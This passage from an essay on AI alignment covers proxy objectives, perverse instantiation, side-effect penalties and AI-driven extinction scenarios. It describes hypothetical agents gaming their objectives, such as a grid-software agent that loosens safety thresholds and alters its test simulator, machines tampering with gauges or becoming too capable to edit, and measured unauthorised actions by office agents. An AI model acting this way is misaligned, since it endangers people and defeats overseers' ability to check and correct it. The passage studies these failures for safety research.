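The machine keeps moving resources from diversity to revenue, which helps people at first and later harms them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), which is roughly how much true utility people gain for each unit of resources spent on it. In this example the sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 1/4 for revenue and 1/12 for diversity, so resources do three times as much good when they go to revenue. When revenue has reached 7 and diversity has fallen to 1, the sensitivities are 1/14 and 1/2. The machine is now giving up seven units of diversity for each unit of revenue, and it continues because the proxy score is still rising.

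Leaving out fewer attributes does less damage. With the same figures, optimising a proxy that included three of the four attributes would bring each of those three to 5.77 and the missing one to zero. True utility would be 17.3, below the best possible 20 but above the starting 16, so an incomplete proxy does not always leave people worse off than before.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives a sufficient condition for this damage. Ignoring the lower bounds for now, the condition is that the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and true utility of at least u is *compact* for every u. Here, a set is compact if it includes its boundary and does not extend to infinity in any direction. So if one pushes the world far enough in any direction, it either violates C(s) ≤ 0 or has a true utility below u.

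The theorem covers any proxy, any attribute k that the proxy omits, and any level of true utility u, however terrible. If the condition holds, there is some number B such that optimisation will eventually push true utility down to u or below whenever the lower bound of k is less than B. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that this guarantee holds only if the condition does.

The reasoning resembles the proof of Theorem 1. The set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy score. If attribute k can fall further, the machine can lower it, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and exceed that score. Any feasible state with a higher score is outside the set, so its true utility is less than u.

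All these results assume the proxy stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study objectives that people revise over time. Neth considers this remedy hard to carry out because people would have to measure the attributes they had left out of the proxy.

### Neth's criticisms

Neth argues that Theorem 2 does not properly explain why optimising a proxy does harm. The theorem guarantees harm only if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, and perhaps it can't. He gives an example with two attributes, x for happiness and y for beauty. True utility is x + y, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the constraint is

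2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a true utility of 6.64. A machine that maximises happiness alone goes to x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a true utility of 4.25. If both attributes started at 3, true utility has fallen from 6 to 4.25, but if both started at 2, it has risen from 4 to 4.25. The compactness condition holds in either case, and only the lower bound on beauty prevents a loss in the second.

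Theorem 2 does guarantee that the damage can grow without limit as that bound is lowered. Suppose that beauty could fall as far as −10, a hideous world. The machine would drive it to −10 to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and true utility would be about −5.7. However much further beauty could fall, happiness would never exceed 4.32, so the machine would gain at most 0.07 in happiness for any amount of damage.

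Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any true utility that is bounded below, meaning any for which there is a limit to how bad things can get. If no state has a utility below zero, then every feasible state has a utility of at least zero. The set of feasible states is unbounded, because attributes without lower bounds can fall forever without violating the resource constraint. The set is therefore not compact, and Theorem 2 does not apply. But Neth points out that limiting how bad things can get does not make proxies safe. He replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks the states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. The machine still goes to the same corner, and people still prefer the balanced state.

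If nothing is worse than everyone dying, and all states in which everyone is dead are equally bad, then true utility is bounded below. Theorem 2 therefore doesn't help with questions of survival, such as the steel illustration, in which the machine kills everyone.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state that maximises true utility has at least one unmentioned attribute above its lower bound. This means that the best outcome devotes some of the available resources to what the proxy leaves out. By Theorem 1, maximising the proxy drives all the unmentioned attributes to their lower bounds, so it cannot lead to any such state.

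Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing the attributes to people bargaining over a fixed budget. The proxy represents only some of the attributes, and a fair bargain would be unlikely to leave all the others with nothing. But an outcome can fall short of the best possible world and still be much better than the present one. In the happiness and beauty example, Minimal Balance holds when both attributes start at 2, and the machine still makes things slightly better.

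*Actual Balance* adds a comparison with the starting state. It holds if some unmentioned attribute starts above its lower bound, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start. Unlike compactness, the condition separates the harmful case from the harmless one in the happiness and beauty example. It holds if both attributes start at 3, since no state without beauty scores above 4.25, and fails if both start at 2.

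Neth also defines two measures of the loss. The *ideal proxy loss* is the best achievable true utility minus the true utility of the state that maximises the proxy, which is 2.40 in the example. It would be worth giving up at most that much utility to find out what people really value and maximise that instead. The *actual proxy loss* is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the final state. It is 1.75 if both attributes start at 3, and −0.25, a small gain, if they start at 2.

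Another advantage of Actual Balance is that it depends only on how people rank states, and not, as compactness does, on the numbers attached to each state. It therefore works even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Survival needs fit Actual Balance very well. In the steel illustration, drinking water starts at 5 units, above its lower bound of zero. Everyone is dead in every feasible state with no drinking water, and such a state can contain at most 80 units of steel. Actual Balance therefore holds as long as people prefer a world with 50 units of steel and everyone alive to one with 80 units and nobody alive, as almost everyone would. One such need is enough for Actual Balance to hold, and the illustration has six.

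Neth supports the condition in general by suggesting that the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded and that there is some reason for the way things are. That is debatable, since the world contains a lot that people would gladly be rid of. The argument about water doesn't rely on this claim, because people cannot live without water, however much steel they have.

Actual Balance gives weaker support to the claim about values. The condition applies to freedom or friendship only if any world without that value would be worse than the present one, however rich that world was in everything else. A hedonist could reject this if the people in that world were happy enough.

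People would also die long before the water ran out. This harm therefore comes earlier than the final state described by Theorem 1, although the model can't show how much earlier. Neth acknowledges that long-run results leave open what happens in the short run, and adds that it would be foolish to hope that proxies will start to fail only after we are all dead.

The model also covers only proxies that leave out attributes, which Neth calls subset proxies. But Cross and colleagues prove that a proxy can include every attribute and still cause serious harm by weighting them wrongly.

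### Harm through competence

Theorem 1 describes a machine that can reach whichever feasible state scores highest. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route and explains more clearly why the danger depends on the machine's ability. The paper studies consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes rather than actions.

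Marklund and colleagues compare an untrained robot with a superintelligent one that pursues a randomly chosen objective. The untrained robot moves its joints at random, so it will probably fall over and lie there. It does no good, but it is too clumsy to do much harm. The superintelligent robot would be far more dangerous, because it would rearrange the world into whatever state scored highest on its objective, and very few such states would suit people. Marklund and colleagues count an outcome as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the two robots' levels of performance.

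Their main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards it for reducing the number of outages and for passing regular tests on a simulator. An agent that wrote random code would probably never get a change accepted. A capable agent would discover that most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. It could reduce outages by loosening the thresholds, and then alter the simulator so that the software still passed. The grid would seem more reliable while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grew. The grid's safety margin has the same role as drinking water in the steel illustration, because preserving it lowers the agent's score and the objective gives no credit for it.

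The company could correct this objective once it noticed the problem. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually rule out a particular failure after they have identified it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. They prove that, under certain conditions, an objective is safe for a very capable agent only if it contains at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might find itself in, for whichever outcome is easiest to attain. D is larger the rarer good outcomes are. If most outcomes turn out to be unattainable, the objective has to rank a great many alternatives correctly, which is why a small p makes the requirement so large.

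Marklund and colleagues suggest that the total could be millions or billions of terabytes for the coding agent, but this depends heavily on how rare good outcomes are. Suppose the best outcome scores 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, and both p and the benchmark for a random objective are one in a million. D is then about 9 bits, and the objective needs about 9 million bits, or roughly one megabyte. That is about as long as a long novel and far less than the text used to train a language model. For D alone to reach terabytes, good outcomes would have to be almost unimaginably rare.

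Acceptable outcomes might be that rare if an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will ever observe, since nearly all possible records are gibberish. But the proof also assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other. With real preferences, someone who learns that people dislike one blackout can infer that they would dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes with the same value, but they still assume that each group's value is independent of the rest. Their argument that competence makes a bad objective more dangerous is convincing without the theorem, but the theorem's estimate of how much information a safe objective needs is much less convincing.

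### When the mechanism fails

The proof of Theorem 1 depends on the machine being able to lower an unmentioned attribute and use the freed resources to raise its score. If it can't do this, or if doing so would lower its score overall, the attribute may be safe. The table shows how various changes to the steel illustration affect the result. In every case the machine still has 100 units and the same four floors.

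| Change to the illustration | Units of steel | Do people survive? |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 80 | No |
| Protection from radiation uses no resources | 80 | No |
| None of the six needs without a floor uses any resources | 80 | Yes, if steelmaking leaves them undisturbed |
| Steelmaking requires 5 units of drinking water | 75 | No |
| Steelmaking requires living workers | 50 | Yes |
| Robots can replace the workers for 10 units | 70 | No |
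| Drinking water cannot fall below 5 units | 75 | No |
| None of the six needs can fall below 5 units | 50 | Yes |

#### No competition for resources

If protection from radiation uses nothing that could go into steel, the machine has no reason to remove it, so step 2 of the proof fails for that need. People still die, because the machine takes the resources that meet their other five needs.

Even a need that uses no resources can compete with steel if steelmaking damages it as a side effect. Furnaces give off heat, and a machine that had to keep the surroundings cool would have to use resources for cooling or run fewer furnaces. So a need avoids this competition only if meeting and protecting it use no resources and don't reduce steel output.

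Competition can also end because the machine has run out of uses for resources. Suppose there is only enough iron ore for 50 units of steel. After meeting the floors, the machine has 30 units left over, exactly what the other six needs require. It has no reason to take those resources from people, but no reason to supply them either. This indifference might be enough on Earth, where the air stays at a tolerable pressure without anyone's help, but it would be fatal in a spacecraft, where somebody has to maintain the pressure.

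#### Needs that the machine shares

If steelmaking requires drinking water, the machine will maintain the supply. It then makes 75 units of steel instead of 80, and people still die for lack of the other five needs. The machine also supplies only as much water as steelmaking requires. If steelmaking took 3 units, the machine would supply 3, but people need 5. The machine might also do just as well with hot or dirty water, as a real steelworks often can.

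The outcome is very different if the machine cannot make steel without living workers. It then needs everything they need, so it will meet all ten needs and make 50 units of steel, even though the order mentions only four of those needs. Any steelworks today depends on workers in this way, which may be one reason why incomplete objectives have done less damage so far than the theory might suggest.

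But this protection lasts only as long as workers take fewer units than any alternative. Keeping them alive takes 30 units more than the floors require. If robots could do the same work for 10 units, the machine would replace the workers and make 70 units of steel. It would keep the workers only if the robots took more than 30 units.

#### A lower bound that people can survive

Suppose rain always supplies people with 5 units of drinking water, and the machine cannot change this. Theorem 1 still holds, since the machine drives water down to its lower bound, but that bound is now enough to live on. The same happens to beauty in Neth's example when both attributes start at 2. In the steel illustration, people still die because the other five needs have no such protection. They live only if none of the six can fall below 5 units.

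People could not survive the lowest physically possible level of most things the body needs. Air pressure, for example, can fall to zero, and it is nearly that low on the Moon. People are safe from today's steelworks mainly because no steelworks can push such conditions close to their physical limits. Neth agrees that a lack of control over the world could prevent a proxy from failing, but thinks it unwise to count on this. A more capable machine would have more control, so it could push these conditions closer to those limits.

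Each of these exceptions protects one need at a time, and people depend on having every need met. Different exceptions could protect different needs. For example, radiation shielding might use no resources, the machine might need water, and air pressure might be beyond its power to change. Every other need would still have to be safe for some reason of its own. The company could also deliberately protect every need by setting a floor for each. In the illustration, floors for all six needs would save everyone and reduce output from 80 units to 50, if the company knew which six to name.

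## Can the missing requirements be added as constraints?

The steel company could have simply ordered the machine to keep everyone alive, instead of naming six more needs. A machine that knew physiology would then have to supply water, air pressure and everything else people die without, including trace elements that nobody at the company had heard of.

A three-word constraint on the outcome therefore deals with much of the survival claim. But the company still has to define "everyone" and "alive", and the machine will satisfy those definitions using as few resources as it can.

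### One constraint and its repairs

Suppose "everyone" means the people alive on the day of the order. Children born later would use resources without being covered by the order, so the machine has a reason to prevent births. If the company protects future children as well, the machine has an even stronger reason, because every birth commits it to decades of extra supplies. The company could set a minimum number of births, but then it would have to specify who raises the children.

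The requirement that people be "alive" causes more problems. Patients have lived for decades on intravenous feeding, and people who lie still need less food, so sedating everyone might meet the requirement with the fewest resources. The table lists each problem the company notices and the requirement it adds in response.

| The order says that people must be | The machine may still |
|---|---|
| Alive | Sedate everyone and feed them by vein |
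| Alive and conscious | Wake everyone for one minute a day |
| Alive, and conscious for 16 hours a day | Strap everyone to a bed, awake |
| All that, and free to move | Give everyone a locked cell to walk about in |
| All that, and free to leave the cell | Open the cells onto a corridor of other cells |
| All that, and content | Put a drug in the food that makes everyone content with the corridor |

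Most of these repairs make people better off, since pacing a cell is better than lying strapped to a bed. The last one may do harm, because the prisoners' discontent was the company's best evidence that something was still wrong with the order.

### Wishes and perverse instantiation

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner uses a wheelchair and cannot reach his mother, who is inside a burning building. He sets the pump to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump also has a regret button and avoids futures in which the owner presses it, but that condition is met when a burning beam kills him before he can press it.

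If the owner rules out explosions, his mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky argues that people foresee a bad consequence, such as her death, and then try to forbid the event that leads to it. There are far too many such events to list. Intelligence Explosion makes the same point with a cake recipe, which doesn't list squid and gamma radiation as things to leave out. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality.

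That seems too strong for the example. If the wish also required the mother to be alive and uninjured the next day, it would exclude both the explosion and the fall. It would still allow some of the other outcomes Yudkowsky considers, such as a rescue by a terrifying purple monster or one in which the family dog dies. But he says the monster would be much better than the fire, so how long the wish has to be depends on how much the wisher is willing to lose.

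In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls this kind of failure *perverse instantiation*, meaning that the machine achieves the goal as stated, but by means its designers did not foresee and would not accept. A machine told to make people smile might do so by paralysing their facial muscles. An Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies essay on the book explains that people think of jokes instead because of their natural biases and filters.

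*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, points out that the machine would know its designers meant something else, but its goal would still be smiles. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his essay saying that his point was about the complexity of what designers would have to get a superintelligence to value, and that he had not argued it would fail to predict human values.

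### Why the next plan is often just as bad

A constraint rules out one plan but leaves the objective unchanged. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, gives the example of an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, and its programmers add a penalty for that. It then considers cocaine, and after that a new drug that the penalties don't cover. The programmers ban all forcible drugging by the AI, so it plans to build a separate machine to drug people, then to pay humans to do it, then to advertise heroin to volunteers. After one more penalty it goes back to helping landladies, and everything seems well. Eventually it becomes too capable for anyone to edit, and finds that it can alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

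*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains why we should expect such a sequence. The banned behaviour probably scored very well on the objective, and a very similar behaviour will often score nearly as well and be just as dangerous.

Arbital says an AI replaces a forbidden plan with a similar one when it searches for whatever achieves its goal, when there are too many possible plans to describe them all, and when the designers can't say exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition. It has only nine squares, so a player who must avoid the centre can't find another square that is almost the centre. Chess has far too many positions to list, but it doesn't meet the third condition, because a program can recognise checkmate without error.

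These conditions also help to explain why some constraints work. If the machine has to keep the oxygen pressure in everyone's airways at 127 mmHg or more, the nearest plan still allowed is to keep it at exactly 127, which people can tolerate. But if the machine is forbidden to give people heroin, the nearest plan is to give them cocaine. A constraint is much safer if the worst thing it permits is tolerable, and this is easier to arrange for a physical quantity than for a kind of behaviour.

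One commenter on the Arbital article doubted that anyone would build a system to maximise something "but rule out some bad solutions", because the approach looks obviously doomed. He thought people who want something they cannot define explicitly need a system that doesn't maximise an explicit definition. The reply was that the alternative he favoured, an agent guided by human approval, would probably involve maximising too.

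Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases so far of AI systems exploiting their objectives have been harmless and fixable. But those systems could not stop anyone from fixing them. Arbital recommends listing acceptable kinds of plan and allowing nothing else. This avoids an endless list of prohibitions but excludes many good plans nobody has thought of.

### How people manage with incomplete instructions

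People often give one another incomplete instructions, usually without disaster. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare specifying an AI's objective to writing a contract, a problem that economists and lawyers have studied for decades. A complete contract would settle what each party must do in every possible situation. Even an agreement as specific as delivering 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because it doesn't settle what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

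Contracts have gaps for several reasons. The parties can't foresee every situation, and planning for all the ones they can foresee would cost too much. They leave out some terms because no court could check whether they were kept. Sometimes they leave a gap because they expect to renegotiate, or to let a judge decide, when more information is available. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find parallels to most of these reasons in AI design, and conclude that errors in an objective are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to give the right reward for every possible response to every possible prompt.

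Suppose a robot earns points for carrying boxes across a room, and one day there is a vase in its path. Its objective doesn't include vases, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract pays only for carrying boxes would walk round it, because law and custom have in effect added a term to her contract against breaking things. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or get a bad reputation, and she would probably feel guilty.

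She also knows when the term doesn't apply. If the boxes contain medical supplies for badly injured people, nobody will mind about a vase, though those people may mind very much if it is sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think it would be as hopeless to write a community's norms into a machine as to write a complete contract. They want machines that can work out what a community would condemn, and they conjecture that any robust solution to the alignment problem needs this ability.

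An AI might well know the norms the worker knows, since so much human writing is about what people approve or disapprove of. It's harder to give it her reasons to care about them. A court could fine the steel company, but the fine would affect the machine's choices only if it reduced steel output. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see more promise in an equivalent of guilt, which would lower the machine's score whenever it predicted that people would judge an action wrong.

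If the score depended on whether people actually complained, the machine could improve its score by hiding what it did or by silencing them. The score would have to depend on what people would say if they understood what was going on, and the designers could not easily check the machine's prediction of this. Predicted disapproval is still a proxy, although a much broader one than tonnes of steel.

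Economists also have a remedy that needs no new terms. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that it can be better to weaken the reward for work that is easy to measure, so that people don't neglect work that isn't. Their example was paying teachers a fixed salary instead of tying their pay to test scores. In the steel case, the company could stop rewarding the machine for output above 50 units, so it would gain nothing by taking people's water.

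### Penalties for side effects

A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* offered a wish that he thought had no perverse reading. The AI should make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone, disturbing the world or preventing it from going on as usual. He argued that if the AI can't understand the second half of that request, there is no reason to think it can understand "make ten paperclips". The wish is attractive because it protects things that its author never listed, but to build such a machine, someone has to define "as usual".

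Researchers have tried to do this by charging the machine for the changes it makes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form

reward − β × d(s; s′)

where s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far s is from s′, and β is the weight on the penalty. They prefer this to an absolute ban because some jobs require irreversible changes. A robot crossing a room can go round a vase, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

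This flexibility is also a weakness, because the gain from causing damage may exceed the penalty. The steel machine gains 30 units by letting everyone die, so it will do so if β × d for that outcome is 29 units. Somebody has to set β high enough beforehand, without knowing how much the machine could gain from each kind of damage.

#### Low-impact agents

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed in 2017 that the baseline should be the world as it would have been if nobody had ever switched the AI on. The agent then maximises

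reward − β × d(features of the actual world; features of the world without the AI)

where the features are a large set of facts about the world. This needs no judgement about which changes are bad, but someone still has to choose the features. If background radiation isn't among them, the penalty will not protect people from it unless it also changes something that is.

#### Relative reachability

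Krakovna and colleagues measure the agent's effects by the states it can no longer reach. Let R(s; x) be how easily the agent can get from state s to state x: 1 if it is certain to get there and 0 if it cannot. (In the discounted version, R falls with each step the agent needs.) The measure is

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where the sum runs over all N possible states x. It is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline.

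The relative reachability penalty was tested in gridworlds, small grids of squares in which an agent moves one square at a time. In one of them, a box blocks the way to the goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, which leaves more options open. With no penalty, the agent took the quick route. An older kind of penalty, which considers only whether the agent can return to the baseline state, did not help. Neither push is exactly reversible, so both received the maximum penalty. With relative reachability, the agent learned to take the longer route.

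The measure penalises large losses more than small ones, but the difference can be small. Suppose there are three vases, each either whole or broken, and nobody can mend them. All eight possible states are reachable at the start. Breaking one vase leaves four reachable, a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all three leaves one, a penalty of 0.875. Each further breakage adds half as much to the penalty as the last. If the vases were people and the states recorded only who was alive, the penalty for killing everyone would be less than twice the penalty for killing one person. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback. That would help, but it would require people to specify what they value, which the penalty was supposed to avoid.

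#### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave their agent a set of extra goals and charged it for changing its ability to achieve them. It does not pursue these goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward it could expect to earn on extra goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

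where R is the reward for its actual task and λ has the same role as β.

They chose the extra goals at random, and as few as five produced cautious behaviour in their gridworlds. They explain that this works because one action often affects many goals. Breaking an expensive machine in a factory, for instance, makes it harder to produce almost anything there, including whatever the designers really wanted.

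The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown, which preserves its ability to pursue nearly every goal. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage the agent from improving things.

The weight λ also has to be chosen carefully. In most of these gridworlds the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. It can then achieve none of its extra goals, so the fraction in the formula equals 1 and the agent's total is 1 − λ. At λ = 0.67 it gains 0.33 by finishing. When λ was above 1, finishing gave a negative total, and the agent never finished.

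### How the baseline changes the result

Krakovna and colleagues tried three baselines. The *starting state* is the world as the agent found it. The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

They compared these in the box gridworld and two others, both with conveyor belts. In one, the belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent has to reach its goal without interfering. In the other, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt before it falls and breaks. The table shows the results for discounted relative reachability.

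| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi off the belt | Saves the vase | Pushes the box sideways |
| Inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back to break | Pushes the box sideways |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase | Pushes the box sideways |

With the starting state as its baseline, the agent tries to stop the customer from eating the sushi, because eating it is irreversible. A more capable agent with this penalty might try to stop people from building a hospital. With the inaction baseline, the agent is penalised for every moment the vase stays whole, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The agent therefore does better by undoing the rescue once it has collected the reward. A medical AI with the same penalty could have a reason to let a patient die after earning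 its reward for the cure.

A penalty with the wrong baseline led to worse behaviour than no penalty. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 the unwanted behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi gridworld and 0.98 in the vase gridworld. An agent with the wrong baseline scored 0 in each.

Stepwise inaction did well in all three, but the calculation has to look ahead because some harm takes time to appear. Doing nothing can also be unsafe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the driver does nothing. The baseline at each moment is then a crash, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car. This problem would be much more serious in a spacecraft where the crew die if the machine stops running their life support. Their deaths would be part of the baseline, so the penalty would give the machine no reason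 to prevent them.

The experiments were also easier than real life. Krakovna and colleagues chose each β by trying eight values and keeping the one that produced the best behaviour by the designers' true standards. Nobody could use this trial and error on a machine whose first mistake might be fatal. They also say that their measure can't be computed exactly for anything much more complex than a gridworld.

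*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that the options these penalties protect are the agent's own. The penalties therefore protect human life only to the extent that it affects what the agent can do. The paper's alternative puts the constraint of avoiding harm to others first and lets the agent pursue its own objective only within it.

### Side effects in 2026

Most AI agents now run on language models. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly looked for side effects in these agents when testing a finished system. Some have adapted the earlier penalties to them. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) extend attainable utility preservation and adjust the weight on the penalty while the agent is working.

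*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead starts from an exact list of the changes each task authorises. It tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. The models did what the user asked in 89 per cent of runs, but made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2 per cent. For example, a model asked to reply to a customer might also add a comment to a related internal ticket. Even among the runs that achieved the goal, 12.8 per cent included an unauthorised change. The rate for individual models varied from 5.5 to 25.9 per cent.

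Many of the failures came from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward Alice's email when there were two with the same subject. The models had been told to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking in 38.8 per cent of those runs. The benchmark counts breaches of permission, not harm, and many breaches would do little damage.

Its designers could list every permitted change because office software offers a limited number of operations. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also narrows the problem. It considers only the parts of the world that a contract names, such as financial records and production systems. Within those parts, an action has a side effect if its result differs from doing nothing and the agent can't freely undo it at once. This may suit a company that wants to insure an agent, but it would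 not protect drinking water unless the contract named it.

### What floors can do for survival

Bodily needs are much better suited to constraints than most other things people care about. Instruments can measure oxygen, temperature, radiation and the chemicals in water. The limits people can tolerate hardly change from one generation to the next, so a correct figure will stay correct for a long time. Governments already regulate pollutants in air and drinking water and limit exposure to radiation, so designers can start from existing rules and draw on the experience of people who have enforced them against firms that would rather spend money on production than on compliance.

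The company might not need to know which conditions matter. It could require the machine to keep everything scientists routinely measure in air, water and soil within the range recorded over the past fifty years. People lived through those years, so most of the needs nobody has identified would be met too. This is Arbital's advice to list what is acceptable, applied to the environment. It would fail if the machine changed something nobody measures, or moved people into buildings where the air differed from the air outdoors.

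Floors also need careful wording. Each one has to apply to every person, because a floor on the average food supply per person would get easier to meet as people died. The floor for air has to apply to the air people actually breathe, and the company must be able to check this without interference from the machine. Otherwise the machine might tamper with the gauges, much as the coding agent in Marklund and colleagues' example altered the simulator that tested its software.

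An incomplete list of floors can still save lives. Nine floors are no better than four in the ten-needs example because the machine has both the power and a reason to take away anything people need, and losing the tenth need kills everyone. A real steelworks can poison a river far more easily than it can remove the atmosphere, so floors for water, heat and clean air would guard against the most likely ways for it to kill people, even if nobody had listed air pressure. The effects of some omissions would also appear slowly, as they did when patients on intravenous feeding lacked certain nutrients, so people would have time to add another floor if the machine still accepted changes to its orders.

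*AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that AI systems need to learn the spirit of a task as well as its letter, since approximate definitions of safety will almost certainly remain exploitable. A literal rule may be enough for oxygen. The company could also set minimums for companionship, work and freedom, but someone who gets only the minimum may have very little. An hour a day with a stranger would satisfy a rule about companionship, and no gauge could measure whether the two had become friends.

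## Would a powerful AI leave the Earth habitable anyway?

People have made large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for other species without meaning to. Farmers drained marshes to grow wheat, and the birds that nested there disappeared. A powerful AI, or an economy run by many AIs, could do the same to people by taking the land that feeds them or heating the air around them.

There are two common reasons to doubt that a powerful AI would make the Earth uninhabitable. Humans are numerous, adaptable and live on every continent, so they are hard to wipe out. And an AI capable of transforming the Earth could presumably also build in space, where there is far more energy, so it would give up very little by leaving people alone.

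### Losing the farmland

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, define *omnicide* as an event that kills all or almost all humans. They sort imagined omnicides by who intends the killing: states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. They illustrate the last kind, unintentional omnicide, with a story about a possible future that people can still prevent.

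In the story, language models take over business correspondence in 2026, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. People make friends with the robots, which are patient and keep secrets, and some countries grant them legal rights. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon do nearly all paid work better than people can. Most firms now employ robots and sell to them, and humans are a minority of the electorate.

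Farming then becomes less profitable than covering the same land with solar panels and other equipment for machines. Pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to robots builds up in some regions. People protest, but they have no money or political power, and the robots kill the violent protesters as pests. Most of the remaining people die of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy within a few years of the world giving up agriculture.

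The story is still an example of unintentional omnicide, even though the robots kill the protesters deliberately. Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional if an attempt to kill some people ends up killing almost everyone, but in the story the attack on the protesters does not cause the other deaths. Most people starve because robots can outbid them for the fields.

Suppose a hectare of farmland feeds five people, and a solar company offers $10,000 a year to rent it. A farmer can match the offer only if those five people each pay at least $2,000 a year for food, on top of the cost of growing it. As long as people have incomes, a food shortage protects them by raising the price of food until farmers can outbid the solar company. People with no income cannot pay that price, so the land goes to the solar company.

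Unlike the steel case, the story also does not assume a single all-powerful optimiser. Many robots compete, and the farmland disappears without any of them needing to control the world.

The scenario's political assumptions are its least convincing part. People would have to give robots property and votes, and then fail to protect any farmland by law while they still had the power to do so. Anyone who kept some land, or a large enough share in a robot company, could still eat. The economic mechanism is familiar, but it would kill people only after they had given up most of their means of stopping it.

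The steel company's floor for food would prevent the starvation. Its order does not limit pollution, though, and it does not limit heat either.

### Overheating the planet

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, whether it comes from coal, uranium or nuclear fusion. That heat can leave a planet only by radiating into space. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) study what happens to an Earth-like planet if its inhabitants' energy use keeps growing exponentially.

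The basic calculation needs only a few figures. Sunlight reaches the Earth at 1,361 watts per square metre. Averaged over the whole globe, day and night, this comes to a quarter as much, or 340. The Earth reflects about 30 per cent and absorbs the other 238. It stays at a steady temperature by radiating the same amount, and the Stefan–Boltzmann law relates the two:

absorbed power per square metre = σT⁴

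Here σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and T is the *effective radiating temperature*, the temperature at which a perfect radiator would give off that much heat. T is about 255 K, or −18 °C. The surface is warmer, about 288 K, because greenhouse gases hold heat near the ground.

If machines added waste heat equal to 10 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, or about 24 watts per square metre, the Earth would have to radiate 1.1 times as much heat to stay in balance. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the Earth's effective radiating temperature, now about 255 K, would rise by a factor of 1.1^(1/4), or about 1.024. This is an increase of about 6 K. Applying the same factor to the surface temperature gives an increase of about 7 K.

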